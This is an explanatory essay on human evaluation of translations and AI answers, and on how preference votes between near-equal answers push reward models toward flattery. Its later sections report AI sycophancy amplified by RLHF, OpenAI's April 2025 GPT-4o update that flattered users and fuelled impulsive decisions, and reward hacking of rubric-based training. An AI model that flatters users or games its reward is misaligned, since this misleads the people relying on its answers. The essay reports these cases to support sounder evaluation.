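| Equal within the margin | The 90% interval lies inside 45–55% | Raters detect them | A wins 51% of 1,200 votes | Use either model for this purpose |
| The test was insensitive | Any result except a clear lead | Raters miss them | A wins 51% of 1,200 votes, but raters choose the sound answer in only 55% of the hardest anchor pairs | Replace the raters who failed, improve the prompts or layout, and repeat the test |
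| More votes are needed | The 95% interval includes 50%, and the 90% interval extends outside 45–55% | Raters detect them | A wins 52% of 300 votes | Run a larger test, with its size fixed in advance |

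## What happened when machine translation reached the human level

Machine translation researchers have so far tried these procedures on text more fully than anyone else. They hid control items among the real ones, hired professional raters, and moved from rating sentences to rating whole documents. They also argued for years about whether machines had caught up with human translators. Much of this happened at WMT, the annual competition mentioned earlier.

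### Hidden controls at WMT

For several years from 2017, WMT ranked systems by Direct Assessment, a method that Yvette Graham and colleagues developed. A rater saw one translation at a time and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how well it conveyed the meaning. Raters worked through batches of 100 translations, each with three kinds of hidden control.

| Control | How the organisers made it | What a careful rater does | Counterpart in listening tests |
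|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded translation | They replaced a run of words in a machine translation with words from an unrelated text | Scores it below the undamaged version | Anchor |
| Exact repeat | They showed the same translation again later | Gives it a similar score | Repeated item |
| Human translation | They slipped in a professional's version | Gives it a high score | Hidden reference |

Raters' scores counted only if they rated degraded translations significantly lower than the originals. Suppose a rater scores ten degraded translations 12 points lower on average than the originals, with a standard deviation of 15. A t-test like the one for codec listeners gives t = 12/(15/√10) = 2.5, which is above the threshold of 1.8, so the rater's scores are kept. If the average drop is only 5 points, t = 1.1 and all of the rater's scores are discarded.

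These controls were good at catching people who moved the slider at random. Like the easy anchor in the Ottawa codec test, they were much weaker evidence of skill, because almost anyone can spot a run of unrelated words. The third control also depended on human translations being better than machine ones, which was soon disputed.

### The parity claim and its re-tests

In March 2018, a Microsoft team announced that its system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. Bilingual raters used Direct Assessment to judge how accurately single translated sentences conveyed the Chinese. The system and the professional translators both averaged about 69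 points.

Under this definition, a null result establishes parity even if no one has checked whether the test could detect a difference. Two groups soon repeated the comparison with a more demanding design.

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators to choose between human and machine translations of the same text. Some saw single sentences and others saw whole articles. Each row below is based on about 200 judgements.

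| Question and unit | Machine better | Tie | Human better | Human share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% | 46% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% | 58% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% | 62% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% | 69% |

The first row matches Microsoft's result. Even professional translators found no clear difference in accuracy when they read one sentence at a time, so hiring better raters would not have been enough. When they read whole articles, the share of votes for the human translation was 13 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about 10 points if the votes were independent. Only someone who reads the whole text can notice that a translation gives one company two different names, or that a contract summary contains conflicting deadlines.

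Asking about fluency mattered at least as much. The translators preferred the human version's English even when judging single sentences, whereas Microsoft's raters had judged only accuracy. The translators' preference on fluency was stronger for whole articles, but the increase was smaller than its margin of error.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) examined another weakness, this one in the test material. Part of the Chinese text had been translated from English, and such text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. On articles first written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine's. The paper also found that professional translators agreed with one another more often than other bilingual raters did, and separated human from machine translations more clearly.

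Because these preferences could still have been a matter of taste, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) also counted errors. It found significantly fewer in the professional translations than in the machine's, a real difference that Microsoft's raters had missed.

Better tests sometimes upheld a claim of parity. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) re-examined three language pairs from the 2019 competition with more context and more proficient raters. It rejected every claim except parity for English to German. That exception makes the method more credible, because a procedure that always favoured the human translator could not detect parity.

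### Marking errors

Another response was to have raters mark individual errors instead of giving an overall impression. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator highlights each error, assigns it to a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and rates it major or minor. In the usual scoring, each major error adds five points to the passage's penalty and each minor error adds one.

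*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) applied MQM, in which translators mark errors, to the best systems from WMT 2020 for English to German and Chinese to English. The translators could see the full document. For English to German, the WMT raters had ranked three human translations first, fourth and tenth among ten entries, while the MQM translators ranked them first, second and third.

Those translators differed from the WMT raters in both skill and method. To separate the two, the study had professionals give each passage a single score from 0 to 6. They too favoured the human translations, which suggests that much of the change in results came from the raters. Marking errors made the gap between human and machine translations clearer.

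No single experiment varied everything, but together these studies give a rough idea of what each change contributed.

| Change | Comparison that comes closest to isolating it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| More context | Translators judging accuracy in sentences or in articles | Human share rises from 46% to 58% |
| A question about fluency | Translators judging accuracy or fluency in single sentences | Human share rises from 46% to 62% |
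| Professional raters | Professionals and other bilinguals judging the same text | Higher agreement and clearer separation |
| Error marking | Professionals marking errors or giving one score | Human translations lead either way, by more with error marking |

MQM is slow, and its core version alone has 36 subcategories of error. WMT now mostly uses a simpler method, Error Span Annotation (ESA). Raters highlight each error and mark it as major or minor, without naming its type, then score the passage from 0 to 100. The highlighting makes them look for specific errors before they give a score.

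### Faster and slower raters

By the mid-2020s, machine translations were so good that the choice of raters mattered again. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had two new panels judge translations of 497 English passages from WMT 2024. Each passage had one human and seven machine translations into Russian. One panel used ESA. The other was made up of 13 professional translators who had passed an editing test and an interview. They used RATE, a new method that grades errors on five levels of severity and scores accuracy and fluency separately. The last column below shows how many groups of translations each panel's overall scores could separate.

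| Panel | Median time per passage | Errors marked per passage | Groups among eight translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's raters, using ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 2 |
| Raters with verified advanced English, using ESA | 2 min 28 s | 3.34 | 6 |
| Professional translators, using RATE | 6 min 19 s | 4.66 | 7 |

The WMT scores were saturated. Seven of the eight translations scored between 85.6 and 90.5, and the raters could not tell them apart. Other people who spent longer on the same translations found plenty of differences.

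It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the raters' skill. Popov and colleagues credit mainly the raters, since the first two panels used the same method. But the new panels also saw all eight translations of a passage together, while ordinary ESA shows one, and the second panel had extra examples of errors. Finding more groups also doesn't prove that a panel is right, because a few raters with strong, consistent tastes would also separate the systems. Most of the researchers work for Yandex, whose system was among the eight, although it finished in the middle on most measures.

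The panels only partly agreed, which suggests that some of the marked errors were debatable. The professionals marked 65% of the errors the second panel found, and the second panel marked 52% of the errors the professionals found. The paper also reports that the professionals caught 90% of the errors the WMT raters marked, but that figure is too high because it counts a passage in which the WMT raters marked nothing as full agreement.

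The human translation and the best machine translation, by a company called Dubformer, both averaged 83.9, but their separate scores differed. Dubformer was ahead on accuracy, by 83.7 to 80.8, and the human translator was ahead on fluency, by 87.1 to 84.1. A client who needs a manual translated and a publisher with a novel should therefore choose differently, but they couldn't tell that from the average alone.

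### The 2025 results

Besides choosing harder texts, WMT's 2025 competition used mostly professional raters and dropped the old control items, which Kocmi and colleagues describe as expensive and unreliable. Instead, all raters for a language completed the same task of about an hour, so that the organisers could compare them.

Human translations ranked first alone in five of the 15 language pairs that included them, and shared first place in one more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall, equalled or beat the human translation in ten pairs.

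| From English into | Human score | Best machine score | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 1 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 1 |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 3–4 |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 9–11 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 11–13 |

Different agencies supplied the human translations, so "human level" was a different standard in each language. The human translation's rank of 11th in Chinese may mean that the machines were excellent, that the agency's work was mediocre, or that the raters preferred the machines' style.

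In 12 of the 16 language pairs, raters still scored the first-placed translation significantly higher than the second. But some pairs had very few raters. One person judged all the English to Czech translations, and another judged all the Czech to German ones, so a clear winner there may reflect one person's taste. The two raters for Ukrainian took 23 seconds on average for passages of very roughly 100 words, which is barely enough time to read the English at 240 words a minute. On the shared task, the correlation between raters ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic.

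A closer look at the Serbian results showed that raters had left some obviously wrong words unmarked and marked some correct passages as errors. A researcher with translation experience judged 40 documents again and also highlighted exceptionally natural passages. GemTrans, a system from the middle of the official table, had the most, at 5.7% of its words, compared with about 4.2% for the human translator. It also made many grammatical errors. Error marking had recorded only its faults because ESA and MQM have no mark for unusually good sentences.

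Professional panels can disagree about where the human translation ranks. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators judge ten of the 2025 English-to-Japanese entries again, on 97 passages. The official raters had ranked the human translation first, but the new raters ranked it between third and fifth, depending on how many translations they saw at once.

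That study was mainly a test of side-by-side marking. Showing three translations together cut the time per passage from 78 to 54 seconds, and the average gap between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. The researchers also hid duplicates among the translations, and a rater's two scores for the same translation differed by 8 to 14 points on average. The top three entries were only two points apart when raters saw three at a time, so ranking them required averaging scores over many passages.

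### The 2026 results

WMT adopted side-by-side marking for 2026. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the results for 16 language pairs from the published ratings. Translations written from scratch by people came first among 44 entries. Machine translations corrected by people came eighth when every passage had equal weight, but second when every document had equal weight.

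Human translations existed for only six of the 16 pairs, so the entries' averages cover different texts and the first place is less decisive than it sounds. The team's own entry, a selection of machine translations, can serve as a baseline for a rough correction. On shared passages, the from-scratch human translations scored 5.7 points above it. Over all 16 pairs, the six strongest systems scored 5.9 points above it. Counting documents equally gives gaps of 11.3 and 11.4 points. By this indirect comparison, human translators and the best systems are about level.

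AI judges do not settle the matter. *FACET*, an AI judge that took part in a related WMT task, ranked the corrected machine translations far above the from-scratch human ones, with average ranks of 1.3 and 13.3. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) suggests that the judge may reward polish, or may penalize the freer choices people make when translating from scratch. The second explanation is more plausible because the human raters preferred the from-scratch versions.

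*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that human raters of the 2025 translations agreed more about major errors than about minor ones. As systems improve and stop making major errors, comparisons between them depend increasingly on minor errors, which will make the raters' work harder.

### What carries over to other AI answers

The translation results support changing the raters and the task before concluding that two AI models are equally good. Developers could give qualified people the complete answers and enough time, have them mark specific faults, and collect separate scores for accuracy and style. This takes much longer. At the median times above, Popov and colleagues' professionals would need about 420 hours to rate all 3,976 translated passages, compared with about 38 hours for WMT's raters. It therefore makes sense to reserve such a panel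 for close comparisons that matter.

But a translation has a source text, so a rater can check, sentence by sentence, whether the translation preserves each statement. This exposes omissions as well as mistakes. Summaries of a supplied document and code written to a detailed specification can be checked in nearly the same way. For an open-ended question such as the one about bread dough, nothing determines which facts a good answer should include.

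Translation also has an established profession, with degrees, tests and hourly rates. Chatbot users may ask about subjects as different as tax, grief and dishwasher repair, so a developer would need many small expert panels, and for some questions it isn't clear who the expert would be. Even in translation, with a source text and trained professionals, one panel ranked the human translation into Japanese first and another ranked it fifth. Developers should expect at least as much disagreement about open-ended answers, and should repeat an important comparison with a second, independent panel before relying on it.

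## Training on votes between near-equal answers

A leaderboard can report two models as tied, but a reward model has to give every answer a score. Training moves the language model towards the higher-scoring answers, however small the gap. Once votes stop depending on quality, the scores reflect whatever else influences the voters.

### What moves the vote when quality is equal

Adding one term to the Bradley–Terry formula shows how this happens. A surface feature is a property such as length, tone or flattery that can win votes without making an answer better. Let Δq be the difference in quality between two answers, Δs the difference in a surface feature, and β the weight that voters give to that feature. Then

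P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Δq + βΔs)))

Suppose one of the two answers about bread dough opens by praising the question, which makes it one standard deviation more flattering (Δs = 1), and β is 0.113. If the plain answer is far better, by 2 units of quality, it wins 87% of the votes instead of 88%, so flattery hardly matters. If the answers are equally good, the flattering one wins 52.8%, and the votes reflect only flattery.

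A reward model can learn even a tilt this small. If the more flattering answer wins in 528 of 1,000 pairs of equally good answers, training fits the scores that make these votes most probable, which puts the more flattering answer ahead by ln(528/472) = 0.112 points. The reward model predicts the voters correctly, so this is not an error in the model. Collecting more votes averages out random guesses but not a tilt that voters share, so it only makes the model's estimate of that tilt more precise.

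### Prolific's HUMAINE study

The value of 0.113 comes from HUMAINE, a continuing study by Prolific, which sells access to human raters. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports data up to June 2026, covering 51 models, 116,536 conversations, 50,769 decisive votes and 23,707 participants from the UK and the US. Each participant talked to two unnamed models about a subject of their choice. They then compared the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and ethics, and picked an overall winner.

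Prolific tried to predict each pick from the conversations, using features such as length, structure, hedging and flattery, along with quality scores from an AI judge. Its best programs were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Having an AI judge read both conversations and name the winner changed accuracy by about a point. Sorting voters into hidden classes didn't help, and features that an AI proposed after studying past choices lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

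Votes were easy to predict when there was a clear winner but hard to predict when the pair was close. Prolific doesn't know whether the unpredictable votes are guesses or real preferences that its programs can't detect, and it plans to find out by having the same people repeat the same comparisons. It also suggests that 66% is a natural ceiling on prediction accuracy because one factor explains 65% of the variance in people's ratings. The match may well be a coincidence, since a share of variance and a share of correct predictions are different quantities.

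To find out what wins votes, Prolific used AI to score how well each model achieved the user's goal, how much it flattered and how wordy it was. For every winner that was less effective than its rival but wordier or more flattering, there were 2.49 winners that were more effective and did not rely on length or flattery. The table gives the odds ratio for an advantage of one standard deviation, with the equivalent vote share in brackets.

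| Advantage | All votes pooled | After allowing for each model's overall strength |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 (59.8%) | 1.28 (56.1%) |
| Flattery | 1.33 (57.1%) | 1.12 (52.8%) |
| Wordiness | 0.94 (48.5%) | 0.96 (49.0%) |

The 52.8% is a fair estimate of how often the more flattering answer wins when quality is equal, because the effect stayed the same when Prolific also controlled for achieving the goal. Prolific attributes the larger pooled figure to weak models that flatter. That explanation seems backwards, since weak models would lose more often and lower the pooled figure. Whatever the cause, a reward model trained without information about which model wrote each answer would learn a preference for flattery closer to the pooled figure.

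Several of the findings are reassuring. Longer answers had no advantage in the votes, whereas Fradkin and colleagues found a clear preference for them in older Arena votes. When Prolific removed the effects of flattery, length and unfounded confidence, the new ranking correlated at 0.99 with the ordinary one, so flattery barely distorts the leaderboard. Developers can evidently resist it too, since newer models were no more flattering than older ones, and one company moved its flagship from among the most flattering to roughly neutral in a single generation.

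Prolific has a business interest in showing that ordinary raters have good judgement, and outsiders can't rescore the conversations because Prolific doesn't release them. The ratio of 2.49 to 1 also depends on how the AI judge assesses effectiveness. But Prolific also reports unwelcome results, including that raters reward flattery and slightly penalise answers that express appropriate doubt.

The trend is less reassuring, because the share of contests decided on surface features rose from 6.6% towards 9%. Between mid-2025 and 2026, the lead of substance wins over surface wins narrowed from about 10 percentage points to about 6. If both figures cover the same contests, the ratio of substance wins to surface wins fell from roughly 2.5:1 to 1.7:1. Prolific attributes the change to models becoming closer in substance rather than to more flattery.

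The vote formula predicts this. If quality and flattery vary independently and have the effects in the table's last column, flattery accounts for 17% of the variation they produce together in the log-odds of winning. Its share rises to 46% if the quality differences shrink by half, and to 77% if they shrink to a quarter of their original size, even though voters like flattery no more than before.

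Some qualities produce few decisive votes. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, 2026), a peer-reviewed paper on HUMAINE, reports that people declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but on the overall winner in only 10%. A developer who trains on the overall winner therefore gets many votes from people who saw no difference in safety.

### How training enlarges the tilt

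A preference of less than three percentage points can have a large effect on a trained model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the standard result that ideal training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(t × reward). The pressure t is 1 divided by the weight of the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point.

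Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief in 30% of its answers, and that endorsements score 0.113 points higher than otherwise similar corrections. Training raises the share of endorsements to 57% with t = 10 and to about 80% with t = 20. A model that starts at 1% reaches only 3% with t = 10, because it has few endorsements to amplify.

These are idealized figures, but Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models. They wrote prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. The researchers also had a language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it scored higher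 on average and rarer on the others, so training can also reduce flattery if the reward model scores corrections higher.

The researchers suspect that people who vote on answers to their own questions, as Arena's voters do, reward agreement more than other voters would, because they may share the misconception in the question. The researchers haven't tested this, but a developer could by showing the same answers to people who didn't write the question.

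Reward models can also favor features that people don't like. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, having more of the feature had a weak negative correlation with human preference (−0.12) but a positive correlation with a strong reward model's preference (+0.36). Across all the models tested, the model's preferred answer differed from the human majority's choice in 39.4% of cases.

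The reward models' preferences for jargon and lists may come from their training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the earlier raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The preference for lists at least partly reflected what people wanted, since the models' choices mostly matched people's on those pairs. But the models favored jargon much more strongly than the slight imbalance in the votes would explain.

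A reward model can learn from votes only about features that differ between the answers. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used software to find such features in seven public datasets, after filtering out questions with objectively correct answers. Headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning in Arena's votes by 19 percentage points at equal length, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. If two models' answers differ mainly in formatting, a reward model trained on those votes will learn mainly about formatting.

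### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI saw the effects of such a tilt in a released product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

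OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. This early assessment did not come from an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the ratings may have been only part of the cause.

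The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and OpenAI's release checks didn't test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The Swedish Radio codec panel similarly missed a tone that nobody had told it to listen for. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery before each release and to let such problems block a launch.

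Tracking whether users come back would not have exposed the problem. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), a study in *Science*, found that people who discussed a real personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced they were right and more eager to keep using it.

### Allowing ties

A forced choice between two equally good answers teaches a reward model that one of them is better. A tie button avoids this if the formula has a place for ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use a model that the statisticians Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967. It assumes that judges have a threshold of perception, α, and declare a tie when the difference they perceive is smaller. If d is the difference between the scores of A and B, then

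P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − α)))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(d + α))

and the remaining probability is a tie. With α = 1.1, two equal answers tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. With d = 1, A wins 48%, B wins 11% and 42% are ties. A vote for A moves the two scores apart, and a tie moves them together.

Chen and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. They separated clear pairs from near-ties using an automatic quality measure for translations and a DPO-trained model for summaries. Adding the near-ties to ordinary DPO made the models worse. Adding them to the version with a threshold did not, and it kept the models closer to their starting point, but it did not clearly improve the translations or summaries.

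*RENEW* (2026), a study of programs that learn to predict what happens in simple puzzle games, found an even smaller effect. Counting exact ties as half a win for each side, instead of leaving them out, changed the results only slightly and inconsistently.

How often people press the tie button also depends on the person. Prolific could predict ties noticeably better when it knew a rater's earlier votes. A developer would therefore do better to estimate a separate threshold for each rater than to use one α for everyone. Even then, ties mainly reduce noise, and the reward model will still learn to favour flattery if the flattering answer wins more of the remaining votes.

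### Dropping close pairs

Many developers leave out pairs of near-equal answers. Chen and colleagues quote Meta's description of Llama 3's DPO training, which used only pairs in which raters had called one answer better or significantly better than the other.

Experiments mostly support some filtering of near-equal pairs. In simulations, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that more ambiguous votes produced worse reward models. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) trained image generators and found that image pairs with the largest score gaps worked best, those with the smallest gaps worked worst, and the full set fell in between. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) compared 84 trained language models and also found that small gaps worked poorly, though no set of pairs left a model worse than before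 training. Pairs from well-separated parts of the score range could beat the usual pairing of the highest-scored answer with the lowest, by about 3 percentage points for one Llama model.

A strict filter leaves little data to train on. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the required gap from one point to five cut the training set from 148,764 pairs to 1,815. The study included no unfiltered run, so it can't show whether filtering helped.

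A program measured the gap in these experiments, except in the simulations. Filtering by human votes is riskier because a large vote margin can come from a surface feature. Suppose the answers in one pair differ by 0.2 in quality and are equally flattering, and the better answer wins 55% of the votes. In another pair, the answers are equally good, but one is three standard deviations more flattering and wins 58%. A filter that keeps only pairs whose winner gets more than 57% of the votes will discard the pair that could train the reward model to recognize quality and keep the one that trains it to flatter.

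Filtering also removes comparisons between excellent answers, and those comparisons may matter most. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that errors in a reward model do the most harm among the highest-scoring answers, because training makes those answers much more common. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and t is 10, about 63% of the trained model's answers come from the original top tenth.

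Zhang and colleagues then trained a small model using rubrics, which are lists of criteria an AI uses to check an answer. They improved the rubrics by having another AI explain what distinguished two answers to the same prompt.

| How they made the rubrics | Trained model's wins, general prompts | Trained model's wins, health prompts |
|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% |
| After comparing one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% |
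| After comparing one pair of great answers | 36.8% | 26.5% |
| After comparing four varied pairs of great answers | 39.7% | 34.4% |

The wins are against a stronger version of the same model. One AI model both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, and several of the researchers worked for Scale AI, which sells training data. The results still suggest that close pairs of excellent answers are worth keeping if someone can say what separates them. Dropping these pairs makes sense when the raters are guessing, but using a panel that can see the difference would be more useful than dropping them.

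### Recording strength of preference

A developer can keep close pairs but give slight preferences less weight, by asking raters how much better one answer is. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five raters compare each pair on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better". Raters could not call two good answers equal. The researchers then trained reward models on the same pairs in three ways. The ordinary method ignores the strength of the preference. The margin method requires a larger gap in score for a stronger preference. The scaled method multiplies a pair's influence on training by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference.

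| Method | RewardBench, all categories | RewardBench, harder chat questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 |

RewardBench measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers, and its harder chat questions compare good answers with great ones. Scaling helped on those questions, but the margin method did not. Scaling also improved the overall result from 92.7 to 93.7 when training started from a reward model that had already learned to predict helpfulness scores. These gains are small, and the test soon became saturated.

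Slight preferences deserve less weight because they seem more affected by the order of the answers. Raters called the second answer slightly better in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%, so the second won 56% of the slight preferences. It won only 52% of the stronger ones. The paper suggests that better models may have written more of the second answers, but that should have shown up in the stronger preferences too. A bias towards the answer read last fits the pattern better because, like a surface feature, it would matter most when answers are close.

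Raters don't all mean the same thing by "slightly better". *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used raters from one company for English, science and programming tasks, and raters from another for tasks in other languages. The first group mostly chose "better", while the second gave many more slight preferences. The companies may have trained their raters differently, or the prompts in other languages may have been easier. Having both groups rate the same anchors, which are answers with planted faults, would help to tell which explanation is right.

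### Weighting raters and paying for expertise

Raters differ in how well they detect quality and in how much surface features sway them. The vote formula can give rater j a sensitivity k_j and a separate surface weight β_j:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(k_jΔq + β_jΔs)))

A developer could estimate these values in four steps:

1. Give each rater control pairs in which one answer contains a planted fault but the surface features match. Define the size of that fault as Δq = 1.
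2. Calculate k_j = ln(p_j / (1 − p_j)), where p_j is the share of control pairs the rater gets right.
3. Estimate β_j in the same way from pairs that are equal in quality but differ in flattery or another surface feature.
4. Train the reward model with these values in the formula, so that it attributes only the rest of the vote to quality.

A rater who gets 80% of the control pairs right has a k of 1.39, and one who gets 55% right has a k of 0.20. The first rater's vote carries about 48 times as much information about a close pair. However, a rater who gets 16 out of 20 control pairs right could have a true rate from about 58% to 92%, so the developer should move each estimate towards the panel's average until more results arrive.

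Movva and colleagues tried something similar for taste, estimating each rater's preference for paragraphs over lists from up to 16 conversations. This improved predictions of the rater's other votes by at most 1.1%. Raters might differ more in sensitivity than in their taste for lists, but the result is a reason to expect only modest gains. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes a method that learns how much weight to give the training data itself, and reports that it works for reward models tested on real human preferences.

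Expert votes can change which answer wins. Suppose the better answer would win 52% of ordinary raters' votes and 60% of experts' votes if both answers were equally flattering. If the worse answer is instead one standard deviation more flattering, and flattery has the same effect on both groups (β = 0.113), ordinary raters choose the worse answer 50.8% of the time. Collecting more of their votes would only make the wrong result more certain. Experts still choose the better answer 57% of the time.

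Results from trained reward models also support this, but they don't isolate the effect of expertise. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compares models trained from the same starting point on different datasets. On the harder chat questions, those trained on three larger or noisier collections scored no more than 60%, while one trained on the small, carefully checked HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. *HelpSteer3-Preference* required raters to have relevant degrees for science tasks and work experience for programming tasks. Its reward models scored about 10 percentage points higher than earlier ones on two newer tests. In both comparisons, the questions and answers differed as well as the raters, so neither shows how experts and ordinary raters would vote on the same pairs. Experts can also have tastes that users don't share, as the MFA-trained readers did.

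### Correcting a known bias

A developer who knows which surface feature is winning votes can correct the data directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs that marked the answer with the exaggerated feature as worse. The reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often the models and people chose the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

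Movva and colleagues reversed the winner in 1,000 Arena pairs where voters had preferred a harmful answer to a refusal. This raised the reward model's accuracy on safety questions from 8.9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%. Its other abilities stayed about the same.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing such endorsements, but they haven't trained a model with it. The method also needs a program that reliably detects agreement, and a language model may learn to agree in ways the program misses.

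All these corrections require someone to identify the bias first. A developer who corrects for flattery may still leave confident phrasing with an advantage.

### Human votes beside other signals

Laboratories use other signals alongside human votes. In 2025, OpenAI described combining reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI didn't give the weights, and its newer models may use a different mix. *HelpSteer3-Preference* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, despite having the strongest AI models to use as judges. It argues that people remain necessary for work that a program can't check, such as an engaging story.

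Alternatives to human votes can also favor surface features. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, AI judges chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Rubrics tend to reward saying more. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something. After training, models met 42.5% of these criteria, up from 27.6%, but met slightly fewer of the criteria about what to avoid. Their answers also became longer and contained more incorrect claims, though the study doesn't establish that the rubrics caused this. Automatic checks, such as running a program's tests, avoid these biases but cover only some tasks.

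### Codec controls for training data

No published study appears to have applied the full set of codec controls to votes used for training. *HelpSteer3-Preference* comes fairly close, with qualified raters, several independent votes per pair and checks on raters' performance. But its description of how votes were collected mentions no hidden references, anchors or identical pairs.

It also breaks one of the ITU's rules by keeping only the three votes on each pair that agree most, as its predecessor did. Suppose four raters find program A slightly better, while a fifth runs both programs, sees A crash and calls B much better. The procedure discards the fifth vote. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, this kind of cleaning raised the raters' agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, but removing dissenting votes raises agreement whether or not those votes were wrong.

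A direct experiment would be fairly simple with programming questions. An ordinary panel and a screened panel with control trials would compare the same pairs of programs on the same budget, without seeing the results of hidden tests. Researchers would train a reward model on each panel's votes, use each reward model to train a copy of the same language model, and count how many of each copy's new programs fail hidden tests. These counts would show which panel's votes were better without relying on either panel's taste.

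## Errors that no rater notices

Hidden tests could reveal bugs in programs that every rater had approved. Codec engineers have less need of such a check, because their aim is to satisfy the ear. This is the most serious objection to using their methods on AI answers. It has four premises:

1. People use codecs to listen to sound, so only audible faults matter.
2. A fault that nobody can hear under any conditions therefore does no harm.
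3. People act on answers, so a false claim or a hidden bug can do harm even if nobody notices it.
4. Raters miss some of these faults.

If all four are true, a codec succeeds when listeners can't tell its output from the original, but two AI models can get equal votes from raters even when one does far more damage.

Inaudible faults mostly don't matter, but sound sometimes goes through more processing before anyone hears it, and that can make the faults audible. In the Ottawa tests, damage that was inaudible after two passes through the codec had become audible by the fifth.

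A listening test covers only certain listeners, excerpts and equipment, so it cannot show that a fault is inaudible under all conditions. The ITU recognizes that customers may discover some faults only after long use. Someone could therefore reply that codecs and AI models are alike in this respect, since a fault that nobody notices in a test may cause trouble later in either.

The reply is right about the tests, but a model's errors can harm people who never notice them. A codec fault annoys only the people who hear it, and they can complain. If a model writes a faulty billing program, the program can overcharge customers by a few cents for years without anyone noticing. Complaints may therefore never expose a bad model, though they will probably expose a bad codec eventually.

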